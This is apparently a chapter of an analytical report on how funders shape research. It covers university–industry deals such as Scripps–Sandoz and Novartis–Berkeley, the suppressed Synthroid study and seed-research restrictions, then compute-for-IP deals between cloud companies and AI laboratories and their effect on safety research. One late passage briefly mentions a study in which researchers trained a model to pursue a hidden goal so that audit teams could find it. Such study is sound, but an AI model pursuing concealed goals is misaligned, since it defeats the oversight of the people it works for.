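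To find out whether the deal between Scripps and Sandoz was part of a trend, NIH examined 375 other agreements between companies and the institutions it funded. NIH's *Panel Report of the Forum on Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994) describes 88% of them as small arrangements for specific projects, typically involving one or two scientists. Only the Scripps deal gave the company seats on the institution's board, a right to see invention reports before the government did, and the power to move unfinished projects. Contracts that gave companies this kind of control were therefore rare, though a review of contracts cannot detect informal pressure. Representatives of Scripps and Sandoz told the panel that public reports had misconstrued some of the terms and that the two parties were correcting others.

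Healy threatened to restrict Scripps's title to inventions made with federal money, which would have left Sandoz with much less to license. Scripps and Sandoz then rewrote the deal. The version announced in May 1994 gave Sandoz less control over Scripps and its scientists. Sandoz would pay $20 million a year for five years, according to the Pink Sheet's *Scripps/Sandoz Finalized $100 Mil. Agreement Slated to Take Effect in 1997*. BioCentury's *The changes in Scripps-Sandoz* (1994) reported that vocal critics in Congress and at NIH now considered the deal a model agreement.

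That November, NIH listed warning signs for other institutions. It advised a closer look at any deal that lasts more than five years, or in which the sponsor pays at least $5 million in a year or $50 million in total, supplies more than 20% of the institution's research funding, or gets rights to everything a department or large laboratory develops. NIH also wanted a sponsor's rights to be proportionate to its funding. As an extreme example, a company that pays 5% of an institution's costs should not get to review all of the institution's inventions and have first option on half the results.

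### Novartis at Berkeley

Sandoz merged with another Swiss company in 1996 to form Novartis, which made a deal with the University of California, Berkeley, two years later. The deal had two of NIH's warning signs, because it was worth $5 million a year and covered a whole department. It is the best-documented test of capture because the university let outsiders study it.

Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology faced declining state funding, and a handful of agricultural companies held so much gene data in secret that the department doubted it could train graduate students properly. The dean, Gordon Rausser, invited five companies to bid for a partnership, asking for access to the data and for money that scientists could spend without company oversight. La Porte (1999) recounts in *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries* that Berkeley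 rejected four bids as predatory and accepted the one from Novartis. La Porte chaired the faculty senate's research committee, which learned the details only when the contract was nearly finished.

Novartis agreed to pay $25 million over five years, a third of it for overheads, and to open its gene database on a confidential basis. In return it got the first right to negotiate for a share of the department's discoveries, including those it had not funded. That share matched the proportion of the department's research budget that came from Novartis, about 30%. Berkeley could refuse an offer below market value. A five-member committee distributed the money, and its three professors could outvote the two Novartis representatives. Thirty of the department's roughly 33 scientists signed up.

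Novartis could review papers for 30 days before submission, and for up to 90 days if it wanted a patent. The rule covered graduate students, who had not been consulted. Kreeger reports in *University Bargains with Students' Rights* that many of them said the company had not interfered with or slowed their work.

The university commissioned an outside review, led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch of Michigan State University. His team interviewed 85 people, including 45 faculty members. Two members of the team, Rudy and Ten Eyck (2006), concluded in *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage* that the agreement had "very little impact" on the department or on biotechnology research. It produced few or no patents or profits for either side. In 2000, Novartis spun off its agricultural business as Syngenta, which let the agreement lapse in 2003 to concentrate on turning discoveries into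 products. In the control-rights model, a company would likewise see little value in paying scientists who control their own research to work far from the market.

However, Novartis had little reason to change what the department studied. It had picked scientists who already worked on plant genetics, and the scientists most opposed to biotechnology were in other departments. A company that can choose its partners may get the research it wants without influencing anyone. The deal was also under intense public scrutiny, and the research seems to have produced no findings that Novartis would have wanted to suppress.

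The reviewers did find signs of influence in a tenure decision. Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor in another department of the same college, was a leading critic of the deal, and Berkeley denied him tenure in 2003. According to a press report reposted by CropChoice, the reviewers had little doubt that the relationship with Novartis was a factor and pointed to possible conflicts of interest among administrators. They took no position on whether he deserved tenure. GMWatch's *Biotech deal still clouds tenure* (2005) recounts that the university, under a new chancellor and facing a possible lawsuit, appointed another committee and granted him tenure.

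Novartis would not have needed to ask for any of this, because administrators who had defended the deal in public had their own reasons to be hard on its critics. The American Association of University Professors' *Statement on Corporate Funding*, written while the agreement was running, had warned that a dominant funder could weaken peer review and tenure decisions no matter how elaborate the safeguards were. The safeguards at Berkeley covered the funded department's research and publications, and the harm occurred outside that department.

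### Whether licensing distracts scientists

Scripps and Berkeley were unusually large deals, and an ordinary licence might affect a scientist's work differently. In *Striking the Balance*, Reinmuth (2025) tested the concern that commercial duties crowd out research. She linked the publications of about 2,700 Stanford inventors to the inventions they had reported to the university, and compared their output before and after reporting. Stanford University's *Technology licensing boosts academic productivity at Stanford* reports that inventors who licensed their first invention published about 0.6 more papers in the fifth year after reporting it, a rise of 26%, which implies a baseline of roughly 2.3 papers a year.

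Licensing did not stop these scientists from publishing, but it may not have caused the increase, because companies may license inventions from scientists whose careers are already advancing quickly. Reinmuth controlled statistically for inventors' quality, but these controls cannot capture everything a company sees in a scientist. Most Stanford licences are also non-exclusive, so her result provides little evidence about the effects of exclusivity. She leaves open whether licensing reduces research at other universities or in particular fields.

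A count of papers does not show what they are about. A scientist might publish more because a licensee suggests and pays for projects, and those projects might displace others. In a survey that David Blumenthal and colleagues published in 1996, 35% of life scientists with industry funding said that the chance of a commercial application had influenced their choice of topics, compared with 14% of those without it. The companies may have influenced these choices, or they may have funded scientists who already thought that way. Scientists with industry funding also published more than those without it, except for those who got over two-thirds of their funding from industry. That group published less than scientists with a smaller share of industry funding.

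### Delay and secrecy

In 1997, Blumenthal's group published the best-known survey on publication, which covered 2,167 life scientists at the fifty universities that received the most NIH money. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Of these, 46% had done so to apply for a patent and 28% (about one in eighteen of all the scientists surveyed) to slow the spread of unwelcome results.

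The survey does not separate results that were unwelcome to a sponsor from those that were unwelcome to the scientist, but the other findings suggest that the scientists' own interests mattered more. The odds of a long delay were about three times as high for scientists who were commercialising their research as for those who were not, but only about a third higher for those who had a research relationship with a company than for those who did not. A professor with a stake in a start-up may choose secrecy without any pressure from a licensee.

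In another survey from 1996, 82% of life-science companies that funded academic research said they required confidentiality while they filed for patents, an ordinary contract right. But 47% said their agreements sometimes required secrecy for longer than a patent filing needed, which is harder to justify.

Secrecy is also common where no company is involved. Eric Campbell and colleagues reported in 2002 that 47% of academic geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper had been refused at least once in three years. Scientists who refused mostly cited the effort involved or a wish to protect their own or their students' chances of publishing. A survey that counts all secrecy therefore overstates how much of it companies cause.

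### The Synthroid study

The clearest case of a sponsor blocking a finding involved Synthroid, the leading American brand of a synthetic thyroid hormone. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. Flint presumably expected Synthroid to do better. Her contract barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent.

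By the end of 1990 Dong had found that the four drugs were interchangeable for most patients. Boots, which had bought Flint, spent the next few years attacking her methods. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* peer-reviewed and accepted her article and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots then invoked the contract and threatened to sue. The university's lawyers would not defend her, and she withdrew the article shortly before publication. Meanwhile, scientists at Boots published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

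The article appeared in April 1997, after *The Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute. Dong and her co-authors estimated that American patients could save $356 million a year by switching to the other versions. At that rate, the delay of two and a quarter years cost at most about $800 million, but the actual figure was lower because many patients would have stayed with the brand they knew.

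Boots's veto over publication did not protect an invention, since Synthroid had been on sale for decades and Dong had invented nothing. Boots was a sponsor rather than a licensee, but a licensee has the same motive to block publication whenever the licensor can test the licensed product. The company's threat worked only because the university gave in.

Universities have since become warier of such clauses. In 2005, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked administrators at 107 American medical schools which terms they would accept in contracts for clinical trials. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. However, half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 41% would let it bar the researchers from sharing the data after the trial, which can prevent outsiders from checking the paper.

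A company that funds a trial can also avoid unfavorable results by choosing what the trial tests. Sheldon Krimsky, a critic of industry funding, told the 1993 hearing on Scripps about a study of 107 company-sponsored trials, none of which had found a new drug inferior to the alternative. BioWorld reported the figure without explaining it. Companies may have left unfavorable results unpublished, or they may have funded only trials they expected to favor their drugs.

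### Seeds that scientists could not test

Companies control access to their genetically modified seed through the terms of sale. Farmers who buy the seed accept an agreement that forbids saving seed for the next year, and in the 2000s these agreements also commonly forbade research. University scientists could ask for permission, but a company could refuse or insist on approving the results. Syngenta's agreement barred buyers from comparing its crops with a competitor's.

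In February 2009, 26 university entomologists who studied corn pests told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that these agreements made independent research on many important questions impossible. The EPA was relying largely on the companies' own data to judge the crops. Most of the scientists withheld their names from the public because they needed the companies' cooperation to continue their research.

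Emily Waltz described one case in *Nature Biotechnology* that year. The seed company Pioneer had asked university researchers to test an experimental corn on ladybirds, which eat crop pests. Nearly all of the ladybirds that ate it died, and Pioneer forbade the researchers to publish. It later won approval for a corn with the same toxins, after submitting its own tests, which found no harm. Waltz's account rests partly on scientists who would not be named.

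In this dispute the seed companies owned the inventions and the scientists needed licences from them, the reverse of the arrangement at Scripps. An exclusive licensee can have the same power over a university's invention, as DuPont did with the OncoMouse. Some of the seed companies' terms were ordinary protection, since a company can reasonably stop a rival from breeding new varieties from its seed. But a ban on comparisons protects a company only from unfavourable results.

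The protest brought results within a year. Companies met with the scientists, and the American Seed Trade Association published principles under which university researchers could study seed already on sale and publish their findings. Monsanto and other companies signed blanket agreements with universities, so scientists no longer had to ask permission for each experiment. In 2011, Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to the toxin in a Monsanto corn.

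The companies adopted the agreements voluntarily, and the agreements still exclude breeding, reverse engineering, and seed that is not on the market. An independent scientist who wants to test a crop before regulators approve it therefore needs the developer's consent, although that is when a finding of harm would be most useful.

### Why licensors accept such terms

Institutions that accept these terms are often short of money. Healy described scientists as "desperate for money" when she criticised the Scripps deal, and Berkeley's department was struggling to pay for its laboratories.

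The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in 1994 how a research firm that is short of cash can lose control of a project that would be worth more if the firm kept it. Suppose a project is worth 100 if a small research firm controls it, split equally between the firm and its larger partner. If the partner takes control, the project is worth only 80, of which the partner gets 60 and the firm 20. The firm would lose 30 by giving up control, and the partner would gain only 10. A firm with cash could pay the partner 20 to leave it in charge, and both would be better off. A firm without cash cannot, so the partner takes control and the project is worth 20 less. Offering the partner a larger share of future sales works less well than paying cash, because it weakens the firm's own incentive to make the project succeed.

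Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai studied 200 alliances that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995, mostly with large drug companies. Firms relied more on alliances to pay for research when they had trouble raising money on the stock market. Alliances signed in those periods that gave most of the control to the larger partner were significantly less successful than the others. The partners were also more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered.

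The renegotiations suggest that the firms had accepted the terms because they needed money, and that many partners gave up some control once the firms could raise money elsewhere. They also count against the objection that companies demand more control over weak projects, which would have failed anyway, since a better stock market does not make a drug more likely to work. Unlike universities, biotechnology firms exist to make a profit, so the study measures only commercial failure. It cannot show how much a mission-driven body loses when it gives up control for money, because part of that loss is research that nobody sells.

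## What AI laboratories trade for computing power

The biotechnology firms that Lerner, Shane and Tsai studied turned to large partners when they had trouble raising money elsewhere. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2019. It had started four years earlier as a charity to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million, about a quarter of its expenses, on rented computers, and the models it wanted to build next would cost far more than its donors were giving. In July 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. The two companies have rewritten the terms several times since.

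### The parts of a deal

The supplier in a compute-for-IP deal is usually a cloud company, and it can pay in cash, credit or capacity. The laboratory can spend credit only on the supplier's computers. Capacity is a promise to have a stated amount of computing power, usually expressed in gigawatts of electricity, ready by a certain date. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may prefer reserved capacity to cash, because it might not find any chips to buy.

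In return, the supplier can get several kinds of right:

- A licence to models and products lets the supplier run the laboratory's models itself and build them into its own software.
- Rights to methods let it learn and use the techniques by which the laboratory makes its models.
- Distribution rights let it sell its cloud customers access to the models. If no other cloud may do so, it has sole distribution.
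- A revenue share gives it a percentage of the laboratory's sales.
- Equity gives it part of the company.
- A purchase commitment obliges the laboratory to spend a minimum amount on the supplier's computers.

A supplier's exclusivity, licence and shares each have their own end date, so it can lose its exclusivity and keep its licence, or lose its licence and keep its shares.

A cloud company can often acquire these rights more cheaply than other investors could. Suppose it invests $10 billion and the laboratory spends all of it on the company's cloud. Microsoft had a gross margin of 66% on its cloud business in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). At that margin, the computing costs $3.4 billion to provide, so the company gets $10 billion of shares for $3.4 billion. The real saving is probably smaller. Microsoft blames spending on AI infrastructure for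 a recent fall in the margin, and a cloud company that could have sold the same capacity to someone else saves nothing.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for commercialising its technology. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive relationship from this investment. OpenAI said at the time that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Universities make a similar case for licensing, which lets them leave product development to a company. OpenAI kept to this division of labour for less than a year before it began selling access to its models in June 2020.

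In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. OpenAI kept selling access through its API, an online service that lets customers' programs send text to the model and get text back. Only Microsoft received the model itself to build into its products, an arrangement lawyers call a sole licence.

Researchers outside the two companies could read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and query the model, but they could not examine its weights. The licence probably did little to cause this, because OpenAI had chosen three months earlier to offer GPT-3 only through the API, partly to earn money and partly so it could cut off people who misused the model. But the licence made that decision harder to reverse, since OpenAI could no longer give the model to another company.

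Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021 and 2023. It has committed $13.0 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 2026. In January 2025 it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier and took a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it.

The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) published a list of the main terms:

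- Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure remained the only cloud for its API, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI by then.
- Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end by 2030 at the latest.
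- Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion.
- OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

The exclusivity had exceptions. OpenAI could run products other than its API, such as ChatGPT, on any cloud, and it could serve American national security agencies on whichever cloud they chose. It could also publish the weights of some models. Microsoft's rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

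Microsoft's rights cover almost everything OpenAI makes in the thirteen years after the first investment. NIH's 1994 guidance treats both that breadth and that duration as warning signs, so these terms would have worried NIH if a university had signed them. The guidance applies to institutions that take NIH grants, and no funder has issued anything comparable for AI laboratories.

### Research IP, clause by clause

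The October 2025 agreement treats OpenAI's methods separately from its models. It defines research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The word "confidential" limits the category to trade secrets, so Microsoft needs no licence for a method that OpenAI has published. "Development" is broad and seems to cover how OpenAI selects training data, how it uses human ratings to shape a model's behaviour, and how it makes a model safer.

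Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or for research, so Microsoft has rights to systems that no customer or outside researcher can use. Without this clause, OpenAI could have kept its strongest model from Microsoft by not releasing it.

The agreement then lists what research IP leaves out:

- the model's architecture, which is the design of the network
- its weights
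- the inference code, which runs a trained model
- the fine-tuning code, which adapts a trained model to a particular task
- anything related to data-centre hardware and software

Microsoft keeps its rights to everything on this list. Because these items are not counted as research IP, the 2030 deadline does not apply to them, so Microsoft presumably keeps those rights through 2032, along with its rights to models and products.

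The status of an internal model's weights is unclear, because internal models count as research IP and weights do not. Internal models are probably an exception to the general rule about weights. On that reading, if OpenAI trained a model in 2029 and kept it in-house, Microsoft's rights to it would expire at the end of 2030. If OpenAI then released the model in 2031, it would become an ordinary product, and Microsoft could presumably use it until the end of 2032.

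Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods end when an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. A deadline on know-how is hard to enforce because engineers will not forget a training method they have used for five years, even though a company can delete a file of weights. The October terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it could use what it learned from OpenAI to build competing models.

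### The 2026 terms and what happened to research IP

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, but they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap.

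Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had agreements with Google's and Amazon's clouds, so Microsoft was approving what OpenAI was already doing. Microsoft gave up exclusive supply in January 2025, its right of first refusal in October 2025 and its exclusive licence in April 2026, as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers. Similarly, the large partners in the biotechnology alliances often gave up some control once the smaller firms could raise money elsewhere.

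The April announcement mentions only models and products, so it is unclear whether Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research IP. The omission is weak evidence that Microsoft lost its rights to research methods, because an earlier joint statement left them out too. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon, the two companies stated that the October terms were entirely unchanged. They described Microsoft's licence as covering "OpenAI models and products", without mentioning research methods, although the rights to those methods must still have been in force.

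Microsoft's annual report, published after the amendment, describes rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", in Microsoft's products. The word "including" means the rights could also cover methods. Terms that an amendment does not mention normally stay in force, so Microsoft probably still has its research rights until 2030. It is unclear whether those rights are still exclusive. If they are not, OpenAI could license its methods to Amazon or anyone else.

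### Several suppliers and no exclusive licence

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gets investment and computing power from several companies without giving any of them the sole right to sell its Claude models. Amazon and Google began investing in 2023, and Microsoft joined them later. All three supply Anthropic with computing and sell access to Claude. Amazon got a small, temporary advantage in 2024, when its customers received early access to a feature for adapting Claude to their own data.

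Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the filing that the company must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion by April 2036, Google about $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Microsoft $44.9 billion by May 2033. An amended filing a week later raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion, bringing the total for the three suppliers to $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes the money even if it does not use the computers, and it can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

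Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, a newer supplier, is much less binding. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion under it by 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

The suppliers also finance Anthropic. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in April and will provide up to $15 billion more in three steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes that carry 9% interest. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic never receives this money as cash, because the notes only cover the rent.

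Equity gives these suppliers little formal power. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners.

The filing is less informative about licences. The 33 exhibits that Rijo lists include a chip lease, two office leases and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for licensing or reselling Claude. Outsiders can infer from the market that no cloud has an exclusive licence to sell Claude, but they cannot see what the contracts allow Amazon and Google to do with the models they host.

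Competition among suppliers probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's early deals. Suppose a laboratory values a block of computing at 100 more than it would pay in cash. A supplier with no competitors could ask for rights worth almost 100 on top of the price. If a rival offers the same computing and asks for rights worth only 20, the first supplier cannot ask for much more. In 2019 few companies could build what OpenAI needed, and fewer wanted to pay for it. By 2023 Amazon and Google were both looking for a laboratory to back.

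OpenAI's agreement with Amazon falls between the two patterns. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. According to Foley, OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

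The Amazon deal is exclusive for only one product. It also had to fit around Microsoft's rights, which were still exclusive in February. In a statement that day, Microsoft insisted that OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, would stay on Azure, along with every "stateless" call to an OpenAI model, meaning one handled without any memory of earlier requests. Foley writes that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but never went to court, and the April amendment removed most of the conflict.

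### What regulators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already examined some of these contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

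The staff found that the cloud companies received substantial equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also obtained exclusivity and rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The cloud companies also got sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not see.

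Access to information and rights of consultation matter for capture because a cloud company can sell a model to its customers without them. They are milder than the powers Sandoz wanted at Scripps, and the FTC did not report that any cloud company had used them to change a laboratory's research. The public version of the FTC's report omits confidential details, so readers cannot always tell which company had which right.

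The report drew no conclusion about whether the partnerships broke the law. The staff warned that they could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing and engineers, and costly for the laboratories to change suppliers. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman a few days later. Some of the findings are out of date, because the staff wrote the report before Microsoft lost its exclusive licence and before Anthropic made most of its present commitments.

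In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so the partnership was not a merger that the authority could review. The authority gave some weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing after the January 2025 change. In November 2024, it had decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions concern the limits of merger law, and the authority did not examine what the laboratories had stopped studying or publishing.

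### How much each side depends on the other

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion, and roughly twice what it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of the year, about a quarter of that year's total. OpenAI's contribution to Microsoft's revenue has kept growing. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. That is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers.

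Microsoft's future orders depend even more heavily on OpenAI. *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that Microsoft's backlog of contracted revenue rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract. Microsoft said that 45% of the $625 billion, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Corden (2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

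The dependence is still unequal. Microsoft made a profit of $133.7 billion in the same year and would survive the loss of its largest AI customer. OpenAI can't train or sell a model without computers, although it now has enough suppliers that no single one could shut it down for long. Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25% by June 2026, as OpenAI issued shares to new investors.

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, which had grown to $16.3 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the $276.2 billion Anthropic owes the three cloud providers equals about four years of revenue. Rijo puts its total compute commitments at $895.4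 billion, but Zinner warns against adding up such figures because some are firm minimums and others cover contracts that either side can cancel.

Anthropic also relies on its suppliers to find customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Because three clouds sell Claude, one could drop it without ending those sales, but about half of Anthropic's revenue passes through companies that also supply its computers and own its shares.

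The suppliers also have a lot to lose. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was already at its 12% cap, so $6.2 billion of its older loans had not turned into shares. At the $965 billion valuation Fortune (2026) gave for Anthropic in June, 12% would be worth about $116 billion, slightly more than Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over the next decade.

### The deals by type of right

| Right | Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft–OpenAI, April 2026 | Amazon–OpenAI, February 2026 | Amazon and Google–Anthropic, 2026 |
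|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | No general licence announced | Right to resell, which other clouds also have |
| Research methods | Until AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned, probably unchanged | None announced | None announced |
| Sole distribution | API on Azure only | None, but products reach Azure first | Frontier, among outside clouds | None known |
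| Revenue share from the laboratory | Until AGI | Through 2030, with a cap | None announced | None announced |
| Equity | About 27% | About 25% by June 2026 | Up to $50 billion invested | Caps of 12% (Amazon) and 14.99% (Google) |
| Laboratory's purchases | $250 billion more of Azure | Not mentioned | $38 billion plus $100 billion | At least $110.0 billion (Amazon) and $121.3 billion (Google) |

Several important terms remain secret. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published the percentage or the cap of the revenue share, though press reports have put the percentage at 20%. Nor have they explained which methods OpenAI has handed over, or how Microsoft must protect them. In its exhibits, Anthropic blacked out the price of its chips, the revenue targets on which Google's funding depends, and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. The exhibits also do not show whether a cloud company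 that hosts Claude may examine its weights.

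## Which safety research gets done

A cloud company can affect a laboratory's safety research without asking it to change topics. The laboratory has limited staff and compute, and it can most easily justify the projects that its licensee and customers want. Whether a project gets done therefore depends partly on who gains from it, and an exclusive licence lets one company keep more of the gain.

### Who gains from a safety project

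Safety research can be sorted by its beneficiaries into four kinds:

- Product safety work makes a model fit to sell. An example is a misuse filter, which blocks requests for help with things like building a weapon.
- General methods help every developer. A technique for reading what goes on inside a model is one.
- Work on future systems deals with models that nobody has built, such as ways to control an AI more capable than the people supervising it.
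- Fault-finding tests examine a product already on sale, and may show that it is dangerous or worse than a rival's.

Suppose every project costs 10, and a company pays for one only if it gains more than that. A misuse filter is worth 12 in total to the companies that deploy the model. An exclusive licensee gets all 12, so it pays for the filter and makes a net gain of 2. Four licensees that share the same market gain 3 each, so none of them will spend 10.

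Suppose a general safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to the licensee and 40 to everyone else. The licensee won't fund it, whether the licence is exclusive or not, even though the method would be worth 44 in total.

Safety research on future systems might be worth 60 to whoever sells such a system in ten years. A licensee that thinks it has a one in ten chance of being that seller values the research at 6 and doesn't fund it.

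Now suppose a test would spare the licensee 5 in harm but cost it 8 by delaying sales. The licensee would lose 3 even if somebody else paid for the test, so it would rather prevent the test, even though it is worth 30 to the public.

| Project (cost 10) | Gain to a sole licensee | Gain to each of four licensees | Gain to others | Does a licensee pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | 12 | 3 | Left out | Only if exclusive |
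| General method | 4 | 4 at most | 40 | No |
| Future systems | 6 | 6 at most | Large but uncertain | No |
| Fault-finding test | −3 | −0.75 | 30 | No, and it may object |

With these numbers, exclusivity gets the filter funded but does not help the other three projects. It may even make the test less likely, because a sole licensee would give up as much as 3 to stop it, whereas each of four licensees loses only 0.75 and may leave it to the others to object.

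The case for exclusivity is weaker than the filter example suggests, because the laboratory could build the filter itself and charge each of the four licensees up to 3 more for the model, or up to 12 in total. That fails if competition forces the four to pass the gain on to their customers, or if the laboratory can't raise its price. Anthropic pays for its own safeguards, although three cloud providers sell its models without exclusive rights.

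Research can also move from one kind to another. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI follow people's wishes. It later became a central step in making ChatGPT, so a general method was worth far more than 4 to a company with a product. The law could cause a similar change. If courts made licensees pay for more of the harm their products do, so that the test saved the licensee 19 instead of 5, the licensee would gain 11 after accounting for the delay and would fund the test itself.

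### What the paper counts show

There is far more safety research than there was a few years ago. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at a set of research conferences and found 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share of papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

The growth has not reached every subject. Over the period, 3,307 papers on safety or ethics appeared at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most of the safety papers, but only 30 focused on race. Studies of racial harm often criticize products on sale, so the gap is what we would expect from the example. The number could also be low because ethics researchers have their own conferences.

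Safety research makes up a larger share of what companies publish on generative AI than of what universities publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability was the subject of 255 of the 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of the 3,140 academic papers (14%).

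The company papers were concentrated in alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend, and in testing and evaluation. Companies published little on the risks that appear after a model is in use, and hardly anything on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

This fits the example fairly well. Alignment makes a chatbot more useful to customers, and a company needs to test a model before selling it. A study of the model's effects on people after it is sold is closer to a fault-finding test. But the company chooses which of its own test results to publish, so a large number of testing papers doesn't show that companies welcome tests that might go badly.

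*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an earlier count by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to judge which subjects the companies had reason to study. It identified three subjects with few or no papers, where incentives seemed unlikely to grow stronger: models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, the behaviour of several AI systems acting together, and systems designed from the start to be safe.

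The forecast for research on deliberately misbehaving models has been inaccurate. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it, although the work directly produced little that Anthropic could sell.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers a reason why a company would pay for such work. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became interested in the practice once they heard this. If a reputation for safety research is worth 7 to a company in easier hiring, a general method that was worth 4 becomes worth 11, and the company pays for it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes the other way. Still, he describes a gain that the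 example leaves out and that doesn't depend on a licence.

These are all counts of papers, so they don't measure the money, people or compute behind each one. They also miss research that companies don't publish. One reason for secrecy, according to the 2024 mapping, is that publishing a safety method can help competitors. If companies often withhold research for this reason, the counts are too low, especially for general methods.

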